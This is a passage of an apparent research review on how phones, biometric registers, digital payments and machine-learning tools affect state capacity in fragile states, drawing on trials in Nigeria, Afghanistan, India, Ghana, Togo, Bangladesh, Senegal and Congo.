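Above all, the blackout coincided with a surge of troops, curfews, roadblocks and more accurate air strikes, any of which could have reduced deaths. The army said it captured or killed 1,956 insurgents during the blackout, up from 734 in the previous three months. Human rights groups have accused Nigerian forces of arbitrary arrests and unlawful killings, so that total may include people who were not insurgents. To isolate the effect of cutting phone service, researchers would need to compare the area with a similar district that had the extra troops but kept its signal.

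The harm is clearer. A manager at one phone company estimated that it lost about 800 million naira, or $5 million, in Adamawa alone. Shopkeepers lost stock because suppliers couldn't reach them, and families couldn't check on relatives who were late home. The government hadn't announced the shutdown or explained it for several days. Many residents were angry, and one said the decision "made it easier for us to be targets". In terms of Shapiro and Siegel's model, the army had stopped phones from helping rebels, but it had also removed the protection phones gave informers and its own ability to intercept calls.

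Boko Haram adapted by moving many of its fighters to the Sambisa forest and becoming more centralised, and in August 2014 it declared a caliphate in the town of Gwoza. Jacob and Akpan think the blackout contributed to these changes. The military offensive would also have pushed fighters into the forest, so it is hard to say how much the loss of phones mattered. The blackout gave the army a few weeks of tactical advantage at best, and there is no sign that it increased the state's control of the region for any longer.

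HumAngle's *What Mobile Communications Shutdown Means To Zamfara Residents* describes a later shutdown in Nigeria's north-western state of Zamfara that affected more than two million subscribers. The security forces had often caught armed men by tracking their phones, but there were too many men to track. A weak state may choose such a blunt measure because tracking needs analysts and patrols for each suspect, while a shutdown needs only an order to a few companies.

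Restoring phone service after a shutdown can take more state capacity than ordering the shutdown. HumAngle's *Birnin Gwari Is Still Offline Three Years After Nigeria's Telecom Shutdown* reports that residents of Birnin Gwari, also in the north-west, were still climbing a hill to look for a signal three years after a shutdown in 2021. A government that leaves a town offline for that long can't receive complaints or tips from residents by phone or offer them any service that depends on one.

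### Incitement in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Social media can also help people turn their neighbours against a minority, sometimes with the state's involvement. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Facebook was by then the main way people in Myanmar used the internet, and military personnel had used covert Facebook pages to spread hatred of the Rohingya. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful tool for people spreading hate. They did not say how much violence the posts had caused, and called for an independent examination of that question.

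In Ethiopia, the evidence that Facebook caused violence is more specific but covers very little of the violence. Gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home in November 2021, after Facebook posts named and accused him. His son sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ruled that it could hear the case. A court might be able to decide whether those posts led to his murder, but it could not determine how many people would have died in Ethiopia's civil war without Facebook. Nobody has compared similar districts with and without the platform, as researchers have done for phone signal.

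In Myanmar, online incitement served the army's own campaign, so the case is poor evidence that platforms weaken governments. In Ethiopia, by contrast, posts could encourage violence that the authorities were unable or unwilling to stop. In both countries, foreign companies decided which posts to remove and how many local-language moderators to use.

### From communication to AI

Phone and internet networks seem to be most useful to governments that can monitor communications and act on what they learn. AI makes monitoring cheaper, and many governments already buy AI surveillance systems. A security agency that can search more of the calls it intercepts has more reason to keep the phone network running.

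The results on censorship suggest that chatbots' effect on trust will depend on what they are allowed to discuss. A chatbot could explain a leaked budget to someone who would never have read it, and so reduce trust in a corrupt government more than 3G did. If the provider avoids politics, or a government persuades it to, people might use the chatbot every day without changing their opinion of their rulers.

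Shutting down the network also disables any hosted model, including one that a ministry relies on for its own work, so shutdowns will do more harm to governments that adopt AI. An armed group with an open-weight model on a laptop would lose phone service but could still use the model.

These are inferences from research on communication, but AI also supplies expertise. Researchers measured what people did after phones gave them contacts and information they could already use. Protesters in a recession knew how to march and needed only to find one another, and Syrian intelligence officers knew how to use a name and an address. Researchers did not observe officials or fighters doing skilled work they couldn't do before, which is the main thing AI might add. To find out whether a tool helps a government in this way, researchers have to compare offices that do the same job with and without it.

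## Randomised trials of digital identification, payment and tax tools

A randomised trial uses a lottery to decide which offices get a tool first, so that offices with and without it are otherwise alike on average. Such trials are rare where states are weakest. In *Strengthening Fragile States*, Blumenstock, Callen and colleagues (2023) calculated that only 0.6 per cent of the trials in economists' main registry were in the 15 countries the OECD then classed as extremely fragile. Their own trial, of a new payroll system for Afghan schools, is one of the few. In a 2025 revision with the same title, they describe it as the first large trial they know of to test whether new technology can build basic administration in a highly fragile state.

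### The Afghan payroll reform

In May 2018 surveyors made unannounced visits to schools in Kandahar, Nangarhar and Parwan provinces. They found only 41 per cent of employees present, and fewer than a third of those had a government identity card. On average, employees had gone 3.5 months without pay. The education ministry kept its payroll separate from its staff rosters, and a 2017 assessment found that the payroll department couldn't say accurately how many people it had paid in the previous three months.

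The reform had three stages. A mobile phone company visited each area, took teachers' fingerprints and gave them SIM cards that could receive money. A ministry committee then compared the list of registered staff with the payroll and decided who should stay on it. Finally, the ministry sent salaries to the phones, and teachers gave a fingerprint again when they withdrew the money in cash from a local agent.

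Blumenstock and colleagues grouped the schools into 401 zones and randomised the timing of registration and mobile pay separately:

| | Early registration, early mobile pay | Early registration, later mobile pay | Later registration and mobile pay (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones | 137 | 129 | 135 |
| Planned start of registration | May 2018 | May 2018 | September 2018 |
| Planned start of mobile pay | October 2018 | April 2019 | April 2019 |
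| Staff receiving mobile pay, April 2019 | 72% | 44% | 8% |
| Staff receiving mobile pay, May 2020 | 81% | 49% | 33% |

The last two rows show that the ministry didn't keep to the schedule. It was short of mobile money agents, and it moved some staff onto mobile pay early to show progress. The researchers therefore scaled up the differences between zones to estimate the effect on people who moved to mobile pay because of the lottery. For example, if the share of staff on mobile pay was 64 percentage points higher in one group of zones than in another, and the share who were satisfied was 6.4 points higher, the estimated effect of mobile pay would be 10 points.

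### Identifying ghost workers without removing them

A ghost worker is a name on the payroll with no real employee behind it, so someone else collects the salary. The ministry hoped ghosts would not turn up to register. In the zones that registered early, about 28 of every 1,000 regularly paid employees never registered, even though the ministry had warned that their salaries depended on it. The ministry was still requesting salaries for 25 of the 28 one month into the reform, and for 16 after a year. Blumenstock and colleagues could see these requests but not the payments, so some of the other 12 may also have kept collecting salaries.

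Fingerprints can stop one person from registering twice, but they can't show that the person is a teacher, so corrupt officials could send someone to register in a ghost worker's name. To estimate how often this happened, the researchers phoned staff and asked seven questions that any real employee should find easy, such as the name of the school's principal. They then compared the scores of registered staff with those of people whom surveyors had seen at work.

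Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 per cent of genuine staff pass the quiz and no stand-ins do. If 86 per cent of registered staff pass, then about 90 per cent of registered staff are genuine (0.86 ÷ 0.95) and about 10 per cent are stand-ins. The actual estimates of stand-ins ranged from 5.5 to 11.3 per cent of all employees, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. Adding the people who never registered gives a total of 8.3 to 14.1 per cent. The true figure could be lower if some real employees failed because they rarely went to work.

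The ministry therefore stopped requesting pay for about 12 names per 1,000, although the payroll probably contained 83 to 141 ghosts per 1,000. The reform had given the ministry a much better register, but the committee that had to act on it belonged to the same ministry that had put the names on the payroll.

Ghost workers also explain only a small part of the staff absence. About 59 per cent of employees were missing when surveyors first visited, and most of them were probably real people. The researchers found no evidence that the reform improved attendance.

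### Late pay, retention and test scores

In its first year, paying staff by mobile phone made late pay more common. About 44 per cent of staff in the control group were paid late, and mobile pay raised that share by 39 percentage points. The money reached people's phones, but rural areas had too few agents to turn it into cash. The average trip to collect pay took about 70 minutes instead of 30.

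By the second year, mobile pay made no clear difference to delays overall, because its effects in urban and rural areas cancelled out. It made delays about 25 percentage points less common in urban areas and about 20 points more common in rural ones, though the urban estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Mobile pay nevertheless raised staff support for extending the system to the whole ministry by 25 points after two years, from 71 per cent in the control group.

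In control zones, 55 per cent of teachers hired in the year before the reform left within a year. Blumenstock and colleagues estimate that mobile pay cut this by 27 percentage points, or about half. They suggest that new teachers stayed because they saw the government trying to fix a problem they cared about.

That estimate is very uncertain. It relies on 1,295 recent hires, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 58 points fewer departures to 3 points more. Departures fell by 6 points in the zones that got mobile pay early and by 11.5 points in the zones meant to get it later. If mobile pay persuaded teachers to stay, the larger fall should have been in the zones where more people had it. The difference could easily be chance, or registration itself could have encouraged teachers in both groups to stay. If registration did have that effect, scaling up the result as though mobile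 pay were the only cause would exaggerate the effect of mobile pay.

The researchers also counted people as having left when the ministry stopped paying them. This measure is sensible when everyone on the payroll actually works there, but on this payroll a "recent hire" recorded as staying might have been a ghost worker.

Pupils near the reformed schools scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in reading and arithmetic, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, but this gain is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The gain for urban pupils, 0.3 standard deviations, is much clearer statistically. The estimate for rural pupils is slightly negative and could be zero.

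It is unclear why urban pupils improved. They took the tests in May 2019, at the end of a year in which teachers' pay had become less punctual and their attendance had not improved. The researchers' best explanation is that lower turnover left pupils with more experienced teachers. But the difference was only about half a year, on an average of ten years' experience, which seems too small to explain so large a gain.

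### Why the 2023 and 2025 versions read differently

Someone who read only the two abstracts might think they described different reforms:

| | June 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 34,000 staff in 1,500 schools | 28,669 staff in 1,189 schools |
| Ghost workers in the abstract | The reform did little to reduce payments to them | The reform improved the state's ability to identify employees |
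| Estimated share of ghosts | 8.4 to 20.4% | 8.3 to 14.1% |
| Delays in the abstract | Significantly reduced | Not mentioned |
| Staff retention | Not among the five main results | A main result |
| Beliefs about the state's survival | Not among the five main results | A main result |

The findings on ghost workers barely changed between the 2023 and 2025 versions. In both, 2.8 per cent of staff never registered, and the ministry left about half of them on the payroll. The abstract's focus shifted from whether the state stopped paying ghost workers to whether it could tell who its employees were. A state can get better at identifying its employees without getting much better at removing ghost workers from the payroll.

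Delays became less prominent in the paper for a better reason. The 2023 version reported that the share of staff facing delays caused by offices in Kabul fell from 46 to 14 per cent in the zones with early mobile pay, and from 42 to 28 per cent in the control zones. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Government Mobile Salary Payments for Teachers in Afghanistan*, a summary from October 2023, still led with shorter delays. In the 2025 version, Blumenstock and colleagues argue that the trial had drawn officials' attention to slow approvals, and that officials then sped them up for everyone. Faster approvals are a real improvement, but the ministry might have achieved them without new technology.

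The sample shrank because the researchers learned after 2023 that the phone company had never really operated in 341 of the schools, mostly because of poor security. Leaving those schools out makes the effect on learning much clearer, since the reform could not have helped schools it never reached. However, about half of the 341 schools were in the control group, which had only a third of the zones, so the remaining groups may no longer be fully comparable. The results also apply only to places safe enough for the company's staff, while a fragile state most needs help in its least secure districts.

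The researchers also treat the savings differently in the two versions. In the 2025 version, they calculate that the reform cost 19.4 million afghanis in fees and saved 29.2 million in salaries, a return of 50 per cent. But in the 2023 version, they noted that the fall in the wage bill was statistically indistinguishable from ordinary turnover in the control group. The reform lost money if more than about a third of the savings would have happened without it.

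### Doubts about the state's survival

Only 81 per cent of employees registered when the company first visited. Blumenstock and colleagues suspected that some stayed away because they doubted the government would last. Registering was an immediate burden, while most of the benefits would come later and only if the state survived.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that registering costs a teacher 300 afghanis in travel and lost time, and will bring 1,000 afghanis' worth of quicker, easier pay if the government survives to complete the reform. A teacher would then register only if she thought the chance of that was above 30 per cent, because otherwise the expected benefit wouldn't exceed the cost. Expectations about colleagues matter too, because mobile money is less useful if few other people have it. The ministry's threat to stop paying unregistered staff should have been enough to make teachers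 register anyway, but they had reason to doubt the threat, and the ministry mostly failed to carry it out.

To test the idea, the researchers used a 2018 NATO survey in Afghanistan that asked whether the army and police would defeat the Taliban. Registration was about one percentage point higher in districts where the share of respondents who expected the Taliban to lose was one percentage point higher. The link was strongest in districts where people agreed with one another. Beliefs from earlier years predicted registration much less well, as one would expect if teachers were judging the state's prospects at the time.

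This is only a fairly weak correlation. The survey measured the beliefs of citizens in each district, not those of the teachers. There were only 31 districts, and with a method suited to so few, the link is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for other differences between them. It disappears when the researchers compare districts only within the same province. In Kandahar, the Taliban's heartland, 88 per cent of people expected the Taliban to lose, compared with 94 per cent in Parwan and 96 per cent in Nangarhar. The result could therefore reflect some other way Kandahar differed.

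The idea is still plausible, but the doubters were right. The Afghan government fell in August 2021, and the Taliban immediately cancelled the payroll reform.

Interviews from after the Taliban takeover suggest that fear also made people avoid the state's registers. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* quotes a former deputy commander in the armed forces who had given his profession as farmer when he registered for an electronic identity card, because he expected the Taliban to obtain the records. Five judges had also concealed their occupation. Doubts about a state's survival can therefore make its records less accurate as well as less complete, and any AI model trained on those records would learn the errors.

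### Who inherited the biometric registers

Human Rights Watch examined six Afghan identity and payroll systems, but not the teachers' register. The six covered identity card holders, soldiers, police officers, intelligence staff, judges and people who had worked with American forces. Foreign governments and international bodies had paid for much of the work on these systems. The records included fingerprints and iris scans, and many also held home addresses and relatives' names.

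Nobody outside the Taliban knows exactly how much of this they can use. The Intercept reported in August 2021 that they had seized American handheld devices that store and check biometric records. Thompson's *A cautionary tale on mass data collection, from Afghanistan* cites people with direct knowledge of the projects who said the Taliban had gained access to databases. Accounts of the army and police pay system conflict. A United Nations employee said the Taliban had unrestricted access to every government system, but a former government adviser had heard from technical staff that their access had ended a week before Kabul fell, and believed the Americans had removed the servers.

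Some evidence suggests that the Taliban used the data against individuals. A former commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban held him for 12 days, scanned his eyes and fingers, and threatened to kill him if the scan showed he had been in the military. They let him go when the device found no match. Members of an online group for judges reported that fingerprints had helped officials identify a judge who was trying to renew his passport. These are individual accounts, and the Taliban had other ways to find people, such as neighbours and captured paper files.

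Being identifiable is still dangerous. *Members of the security institutions of the former government* (2026), by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites United Nations reports of 41 killings of former security personnel during 2025, but does not link them to biometric records.

A new government may not be able to run a system it captures. According to a person familiar with the project, one contractor refused to keep maintaining its system for the Taliban, who detained two of its senior staff to pressure it. Dependence on a contractor can hollow out a state in peacetime, but here it gave some protection. It would give less if the system were an open-weight model and a database on a single server, because whoever captured the building could probably keep both running.

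The Taliban dropped the payroll reform but kept the national identity card. They distributed more than 10 million cards in four years, according to Biometric Update's *Afghanistan hands out 10 million digital IDs in four years*. The authorities have since reported a total of more than 18.3 million, including cards issued before the takeover (Rahmati, *More Than 800,000 Electronic ID Cards Distributed in Afghanistan*, 2026). Millions of Afghans returning from abroad still struggle to get a card because of cost, access and missing documents (McConvey, *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers*, 2026).

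According to Rahmati's *World Bank Warns of Major Digital Infrastructure in Afghanistan* (2026), the World Bank nevertheless counts digital identification, fast payments and data-sharing between agencies among the systems Afghanistan lacks. This is probably because handing out cards is easier than building a system that banks and ministries can use to check them. The old government's registers have given its successor some information about the population, but not a modern administration.

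### Smartcards for welfare payments in India

Andhra Pradesh, an Indian state with a much stronger administration, tried a similar combination of fingerprints and electronic payment. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts with 19 million people introduced biometric smartcards. The cards served two programmes, one that paid rural households for manual work and one that paid pensions to people who couldn't work. Locally hired bank staff checked each person's fingerprint and handed over cash in the village.

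Workers' earnings from the jobs programme rose by 24 per cent, while the government spent no more than before. The extra money must have come from what officials had been stealing. The researchers estimate that theft and other leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41 per cent, which implies a drop from about 31 per cent of spending to 18 per cent. Workers also received their wages 6 to 10 days sooner. The reduction in leakage was worth about $38.5 million a year in the jobs programme, against costs of $4 million.

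After two years, however, the state had moved only about half of payments to the new system. The results are averages for whole subdistricts, including people who had not yet switched, so they show what a government can expect from a rollout with ordinary setbacks. Muralidharan and colleagues found no sign that vulnerable households were worse off, although critics had worried that faulty fingerprint readers would deny poor people their money.

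Payments became faster under the reform because new organisations took over delivery and brought the cash closer to villages. Workers benefited from this whether or not they had a smartcard, but theft fell only among those who had one. This breakdown doesn't rely on the random assignment, so it is less certain than the main results, but it suggests that fingerprint checks helped reduce fraud and did little else.

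Fingerprints probably worked better against fraud in India than in Kandahar because Indian officials had often claimed wages in the names of real people who never saw the money. Once payment required those people's fingerprints, officials needed their cooperation. Ghost teachers in Kandahar did not exist, so no one could object, and anyone willing to provide a fingerprint could stand in for them.

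Andhra Pradesh is also an unusually favourable setting. According to VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments*, the state has more administrative capacity than many other Indian states and put a great deal of political effort into the project, which others may struggle to do.

### Tablets for tax collectors in Ghana

Tax collectors in Ghana often can't find the properties they are supposed to tax. Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Technology and Tax Capacity*, surveyed all 216 local governments and found that in the average district only 27 per cent of properties had a number on a named street. Collectors delivered 43 per cent of tax bills, and owners paid 30 per cent of those.

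The researchers then ran a trial with one municipality, La Nkwantanang Madina. Every collector received a stack of bills of similar value and a randomly assigned area. Half also got a tablet that showed where each property was, while the others used the old manual system, according to the International Growth Centre's *The promise and pitfall of technology*. J-PAL's *Improving local tax collection through technology in Ghana* reports that the trial covered 8,120 homes and businesses.

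Collectors with tablets delivered 27 per cent more bills and raised 103 per cent more tax, so revenue per delivered bill rose by about 60 per cent (2.03 ÷ 1.27). The extra deliveries therefore explain only part of the increase in tax.

The tablets contained no information about which owners could afford to pay. Dzansi and colleagues found that collectors who spent less time looking for houses used the time saved to visit owners again, talk to them for longer and learn which ones had money. The researchers built a model of how collectors divide their time to estimate how much this shift affected revenue. In the model, tablets raise revenue by 46 per cent if collectors keep to their old routine and by 77 per cent if they can change it. The model accounts for most but not all of the actual increase.

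The tablets didn't reduce bribery and, if anything, increased it, perhaps because more visits gave collectors more chances to ask for bribes. A state that measured only its revenue would have missed this, and residents who pay a bribe along with their tax may come to trust the state less.

One campaign in one municipality can't show whether the gains last or whether weaker districts could repeat them. The tablets also needed a digital map of properties, and only 15 per cent of Ghana's local governments had an electronic property database of any kind. A larger trial, which the International Growth Centre describes in *Building tax capacity at scale*, randomises the order in which 64 local governments are offered a similar system. It should show more clearly how the results vary with local capacity.

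### Where the tools worked

The tools worked best when they removed an obstacle for people who already wanted the result. Indian labourers wanted their wages, and Ghanaian collectors had been told to bring in as much revenue as they could. Better information did little to remove ghost workers, because ministry officials had a reason not to use it. They would have had to cut off salaries that someone, possibly a colleague, was collecting.

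Successful reforms also had a local organisation that could do the work the technology did not. In India this was the banks' village staff, and in Ghana it was the tax collectors. Afghan towns had enough mobile money agents by the second year, but rural areas did not. This supports the complements argument over the simplest version of the skill-shortage argument. The Afghan ministry was by far the weakest of the three administrations and had the most room to improve, but its clearest gains were in the cities, where security and services were already better.

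These tools matched fingerprints, moved money and displayed maps, without using predictive or generative AI. The trials are still a useful guide to AI, since an AI tool would depend on the same registers, agents and officials. The Afghan ministry already had a list of people who had never registered, yet after a year it was still requesting pay for more than half of them. A model might have identified stand-ins more cheaply than the telephone quiz did, but a longer list might not have helped much. AI is more useful where the state is willing to act and lacks only the information, as when an aid programme uses phone records to look for poor households in Afghanistan.

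## Field tests of AI in weak administrations

Most aid programmes try to pay the poorest households first, but where few people have payslips or file tax returns, the government doesn't know which households those are. Visiting every home to find out is slow and expensive, but phone companies already hold records of how most households use their phones. In Togo, Afghanistan and Bangladesh, researchers have tested models that estimate poverty from these records, making this the best-documented use of AI in weak administrations.

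### How call records become a poverty estimate

The records show how people use their phones but not what they say. According to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), a call record typically holds both phone numbers, the time, the length of the call and the tower that carried it. Operators also log text messages, mobile data and mobile money. Researchers turn these logs into poverty estimates in four steps:

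1. Interviewers survey a few thousand households and work out how much each one consumes.
2. Programmers summarise the phone records of those households as a long list of statistics, such as how often someone adds credit, how many different people they call and how much they move around.
3. A model learns which combinations of these statistics go with low consumption.
4. The model estimates consumption for people nobody has surveyed, and the programme pays those with the lowest estimates until the money runs out.

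The usual test of such a model is its recall, the share of truly poor people it finds. In the tests below, the programme can pay exactly as many people as count as poor, so each poor person the model misses leaves a payment for someone better off. Recall is therefore also the share of payments that go to poor people.

### Togo's Novissi programme

Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, when pandemic lockdowns stopped many people from working. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census was from 2011. But its 2019 voter roll listed people's occupations, so it began by paying informal workers around the capital. People registered by dialling a code on any mobile phone and received the money on that phone.

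Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) helped Togo's government extend the programme to rural areas, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and a model based on phone data to rank people within them. There was enough money for 29 per cent of the people in those cantons. The charity GiveDirectly, a partner in the expansion, says over 140,000 people received payments.

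The researchers compared the model with other methods the government could have used at the time, both in the 100 cantons and in a hypothetical national programme:

| Method | Recall in the 100 poorest cantons | Recall in a national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 47% | 50% |
| Pay everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39% | 45% |
| Pay everyone in the poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
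| Pay people in the poorest occupations | 41% | 52% |
| Pay people who spend least on calls and texts | 32% | 40% |
| Lottery | 30% | 29% |

Compared with the two geographic methods, the phone model reduced exclusion errors (poor people wrongly left out) by 4 to 21 per cent. The larger figure comes from the rural programme, where paying by canton would have missed 67 per cent of the poorest people and the phone model missed 53 per cent. The smaller comes from the national simulation, where the error rate fell from 52 to 50 per cent. The World Bank's 2026 report gives the reduction as an impossible "421 percent", apparently because the dash was dropped from "4–21".

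The model was a moderate improvement on crude alternatives, though simply paying farm workers did slightly better in the national simulation. The rural result also depends on an imperfect measure of poverty. The researchers couldn't measure consumption over the phone, so they estimated it from things like the assets people owned, which captures only about half of the variation in consumption.

Many poor people dropped out before the model ranked anyone. Only about 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 per cent of those succeeded. Suppose that 100 of the poorest adults had a phone and a voter card, and that the losses at each stage were independent. About 40 would have tried to register, 29 would have succeeded and the model would have picked 14. A perfect model would have picked all 29. If all 100 had been persuaded to try, the same model would have picked 34, so a good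 radio campaign to encourage registration might have helped more than a better model.

The phone requirement excluded people too. In the 2018–19 survey, 33 per cent of rural women had a phone, compared with 71 per cent of rural men. The model was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men, but it could only rank people with phone records.

Phone models also go out of date. When the model or its phone data were about 18 months old, the share of payments going to poor people fell by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly as much as the model had gained over geographic methods. To keep using one, a government would need regular new surveys and someone to retrain the model. University researchers from the United States and Germany did this work in Togo, so Novissi's fast payments don't show that the state could have delivered money as quickly without them.

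### Predictions without payments in Afghanistan

In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) tested whether machine learning and phone records could be used to identify households eligible for a programme for Afghanistan's "ultra-poor". They had survey data on both eligible and ineligible households.

The measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen better-off one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the phone model scored 0.68, compared with 0.73 for a survey of household assets and 0.71 for a survey of consumption. Combining phone and survey data was more accurate than using either alone.

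The World Bank describes the Afghan results as more mixed than Togo's, but the phone model scored close to the 0.70 it achieved in rural Togo. The more important difference is that the Afghan study only tested predictions. It didn't show whether a ministry could have obtained the phone records, run the model and paid the right people during a war.

Phone records can also help a government find people for reasons other than aid, and the Taliban have reportedly demanded access to them.

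### Bangladesh and the price of accuracy

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) reports a tougher comparison in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh that hosts many Rohingya refugees. GiveDirectly wanted to pay the poorest 21 per cent of about 106,000 households. The researchers measured consumption in 5,006 of these households and tested several ways of identifying the poorest.

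The most accurate was a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from things an interviewer can check, such as the roof, the number of rooms and whether there is a fridge. The table applies each method's recall in the survey to all 106,000 households, of which the poorest 21 per cent would be about 22,260:

| Method | Recall | Poor households found |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test (45 household characteristics) | 52% | about 11,600 |
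| Ten-question poverty scorecard | 42% | about 9,300 |
| Phone model (1,578 statistics per phone) | 32% | about 7,100 |
| Choice by a meeting of neighbours | 26% | about 5,800 |
| Lottery | 21% | about 4,700 |

The phone model would have found about 2,400 more poor households than a lottery, and the proxy means test about 6,900 more. Neighbours' meetings were even worse at this than the phone model, but the neighbours may not have been judging need by consumption alone. They were more likely to choose widows and widowers, who may need help even if their consumption isn't among the lowest. The World Bank says the phone method "arguably failed" in Bangladesh, and reports that only 45 per cent of households thought it was fair.

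The main difficulty was that people in the area were similarly poor, so it was hard to tell from their phone habits who was poorest. The same model might do better across a whole country, where differences in wealth are larger. The World Bank attributes part of the problem to poor households that have no phone or often change numbers, but this can explain only a small part of it. The researchers couldn't link 6 per cent of households to phone records. Households without phones weren't poorer on average than the others, and if the unlinked households were as likely to be poor as the rest, they would account for about 1,300 of the 15,100 poor households the model missed.

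Aiken and colleagues argue that the phone method can still be the better choice because it is cheap. A proxy means test requires a visit to every household, but a trained phone model can rank another million people at almost no extra cost. For a $5 million programme in Cox's Bazar, they estimate that targeting would cost $177,900 with the proxy means test and $46,600 with phone records. That would leave $229 for each chosen household with the proxy means test and $236 with the phone model.

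An extra $7 each doesn't make up for choosing so many of the wrong households. To compare the methods, the researchers assumed that a dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much. On that basis, the proxy means test achieved 58.5 per cent of the benefit of perfect targeting, and the phone model 45.1 per cent.

The result can reverse in favour of phone records when a programme has to screen many people with little money. Bangladesh has 41 million households, so visiting them all would cost about $51 million even at $1.25 each, the unusually low cost in Cox's Bazar. Some of the government's cash programmes have a total budget of only $10 million. With the Bangladeshi data, phone records are the better choice if the budget is below about $4 per household screened. If each visit costs a more typical $4, that threshold rises to $15. Aiken and colleagues estimate that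 phone records would be the best option for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes.

In Togo, the same calculation put the phone model slightly ahead, with 68.1 per cent of the possible benefit against 65.7 per cent for the method based on household visits. The calculation leaves out households without matching phone records, which favours the phone model. But its total cost for household visits implies a price of $1.25 each, although the paper gives the Togolese price as $4. At $4, the phone model's lead would be larger.

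All these estimates assume that phone companies provide their data for free. In Bangladesh, the companies' staff also ran the researchers' code, so neither the researchers nor the government saw call records linked to people's names. GiveDirectly says the American aid agency USAID and Google's charitable arm funded the pilot. A poor ministry would have to negotiate access and privacy rules itself, and the method is cheap only if those negotiations succeed.

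### Tax inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

A tax office has a similar problem to an aid programme, since it can audit only a few firms and wants to find the ones that owe most. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field test in Senegal in which tax inspectors chose half of the year's audits and an algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm gave each firm a risk score based on newly digitised tax data.

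The audits the algorithm selected uncovered 47 per cent less evasion than those the inspectors chose, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The office was also 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out. It had a list of names and did not fully act on it, as also happened with the ghost workers on the Afghan payroll.

Inspectors' audits brought in more money in every version of the study, but the size of their advantage has changed. *How to target enforcement at scale?*, a 2021 draft, reported that both methods found similar rates of evasion, and that inspectors' audits led to higher fines because inspectors chose larger firms. An earlier abstract by Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89 per cent.

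The researchers estimate that a more sophisticated model, using machine learning, would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They think inspectors did well because they had expertise in a complex task, while the data were limited. For example, an inspector may have heard that a firm has opened a second warehouse, even if it does not appear on any tax return.

### Property values in Dakar

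The same tax administration got the opposite result when it used an algorithm to value property. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied a census of more than 41,600 properties in 94 neighbourhoods of Dakar, the capital. In 47 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, officials valued each property using their own judgement. In the other 47, an algorithm set the value from satellite images and details the officials recorded. The researchers also tested a version that used no information from the officials, only a property's location and built area.

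They compared all three methods with valuations by certified professionals for 2,289 properties. The algorithm that used details entered by officials reduced the average error by 45 per cent, and the simpler one that did not use those details reduced it by 56 per cent. The simpler algorithm was more accurate because officials often entered the details wrongly.

Officials had also undervalued expensive homes, so the richest owners faced the lowest tax rates. The law implied a rate of 8.6 per cent of rental value for the most expensive fifth of properties, but officials' valuations reduced the effective rate to 1.7 per cent. With the simpler algorithm, the effective rate was 6.6 per cent.

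Bribery could have led officials to undervalue expensive homes, but the researchers found little sign of it. Officials also undervalued these homes in a separate exercise, where they worked from photographs and had nothing to gain from a low figure. They mostly didn't know what such homes were worth. This is good evidence for the skill-shortage argument, because the algorithm supplied knowledge that the office lacked. Officials were, however, less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest fifth of properties.

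Knebelmann and colleagues suggest two reasons why the audit algorithm did worse. They built the property algorithm using 4,916 professional valuations as examples of correct answers, but nobody had a similar record of how much tax each firm was evading, so the audit algorithm relied on general rules about risk. The audit algorithm was also compared with highly skilled inspectors, whereas the property algorithm replaced guesses by field staff. An AI tool seems most likely to help a tax office when experts can supply correct answers for a sample of cases and the office's own staff can't do the task well.

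Better valuations do not by themselves bring in more tax, however. The algorithm raised the total value of tax assessments by 68 per cent, but a separate agency delivers the bills and collects the money, and only about 9 per cent of owners in the areas studied had been paying. The researchers found that people were about as willing to pay when an algorithm had set the value, although they tested this with hypothetical bills.

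### Property values in Kananga

Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, has a much weaker administration. In *Using Machine Learning to Create a Property Tax Roll* (2023), Bergeron, Fournier and colleagues tried to value every property there from a small sample. Government surveyors valued 1,654 of the city's 48,000 properties, or about 3 per cent, according to *Using Machine Learning and Computer Vision to Increase Property Tax Collection*, a project description by the tax research centre ICTD.

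Photographs were a poor basis for the valuations. The best model trained on them valued only 9 per cent of properties within 20 per cent of the surveyors' estimates. Models that used simpler information, such as the characteristics of the property and its neighbourhood, did better. Bergeron and colleagues conclude that a government able to visit only a few properties could still use simple machine learning to build a tax roll.

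That would be a real gain in legibility for a city with almost no property records, but the test measured accuracy and did not measure revenue. Knebelmann and colleagues note that Kananga has charged property owners one of two flat fees. An accurate valuation would not change anybody's bill unless the authorities replaced those fees with a tax based on value.

### Sharing out medicines and court cases

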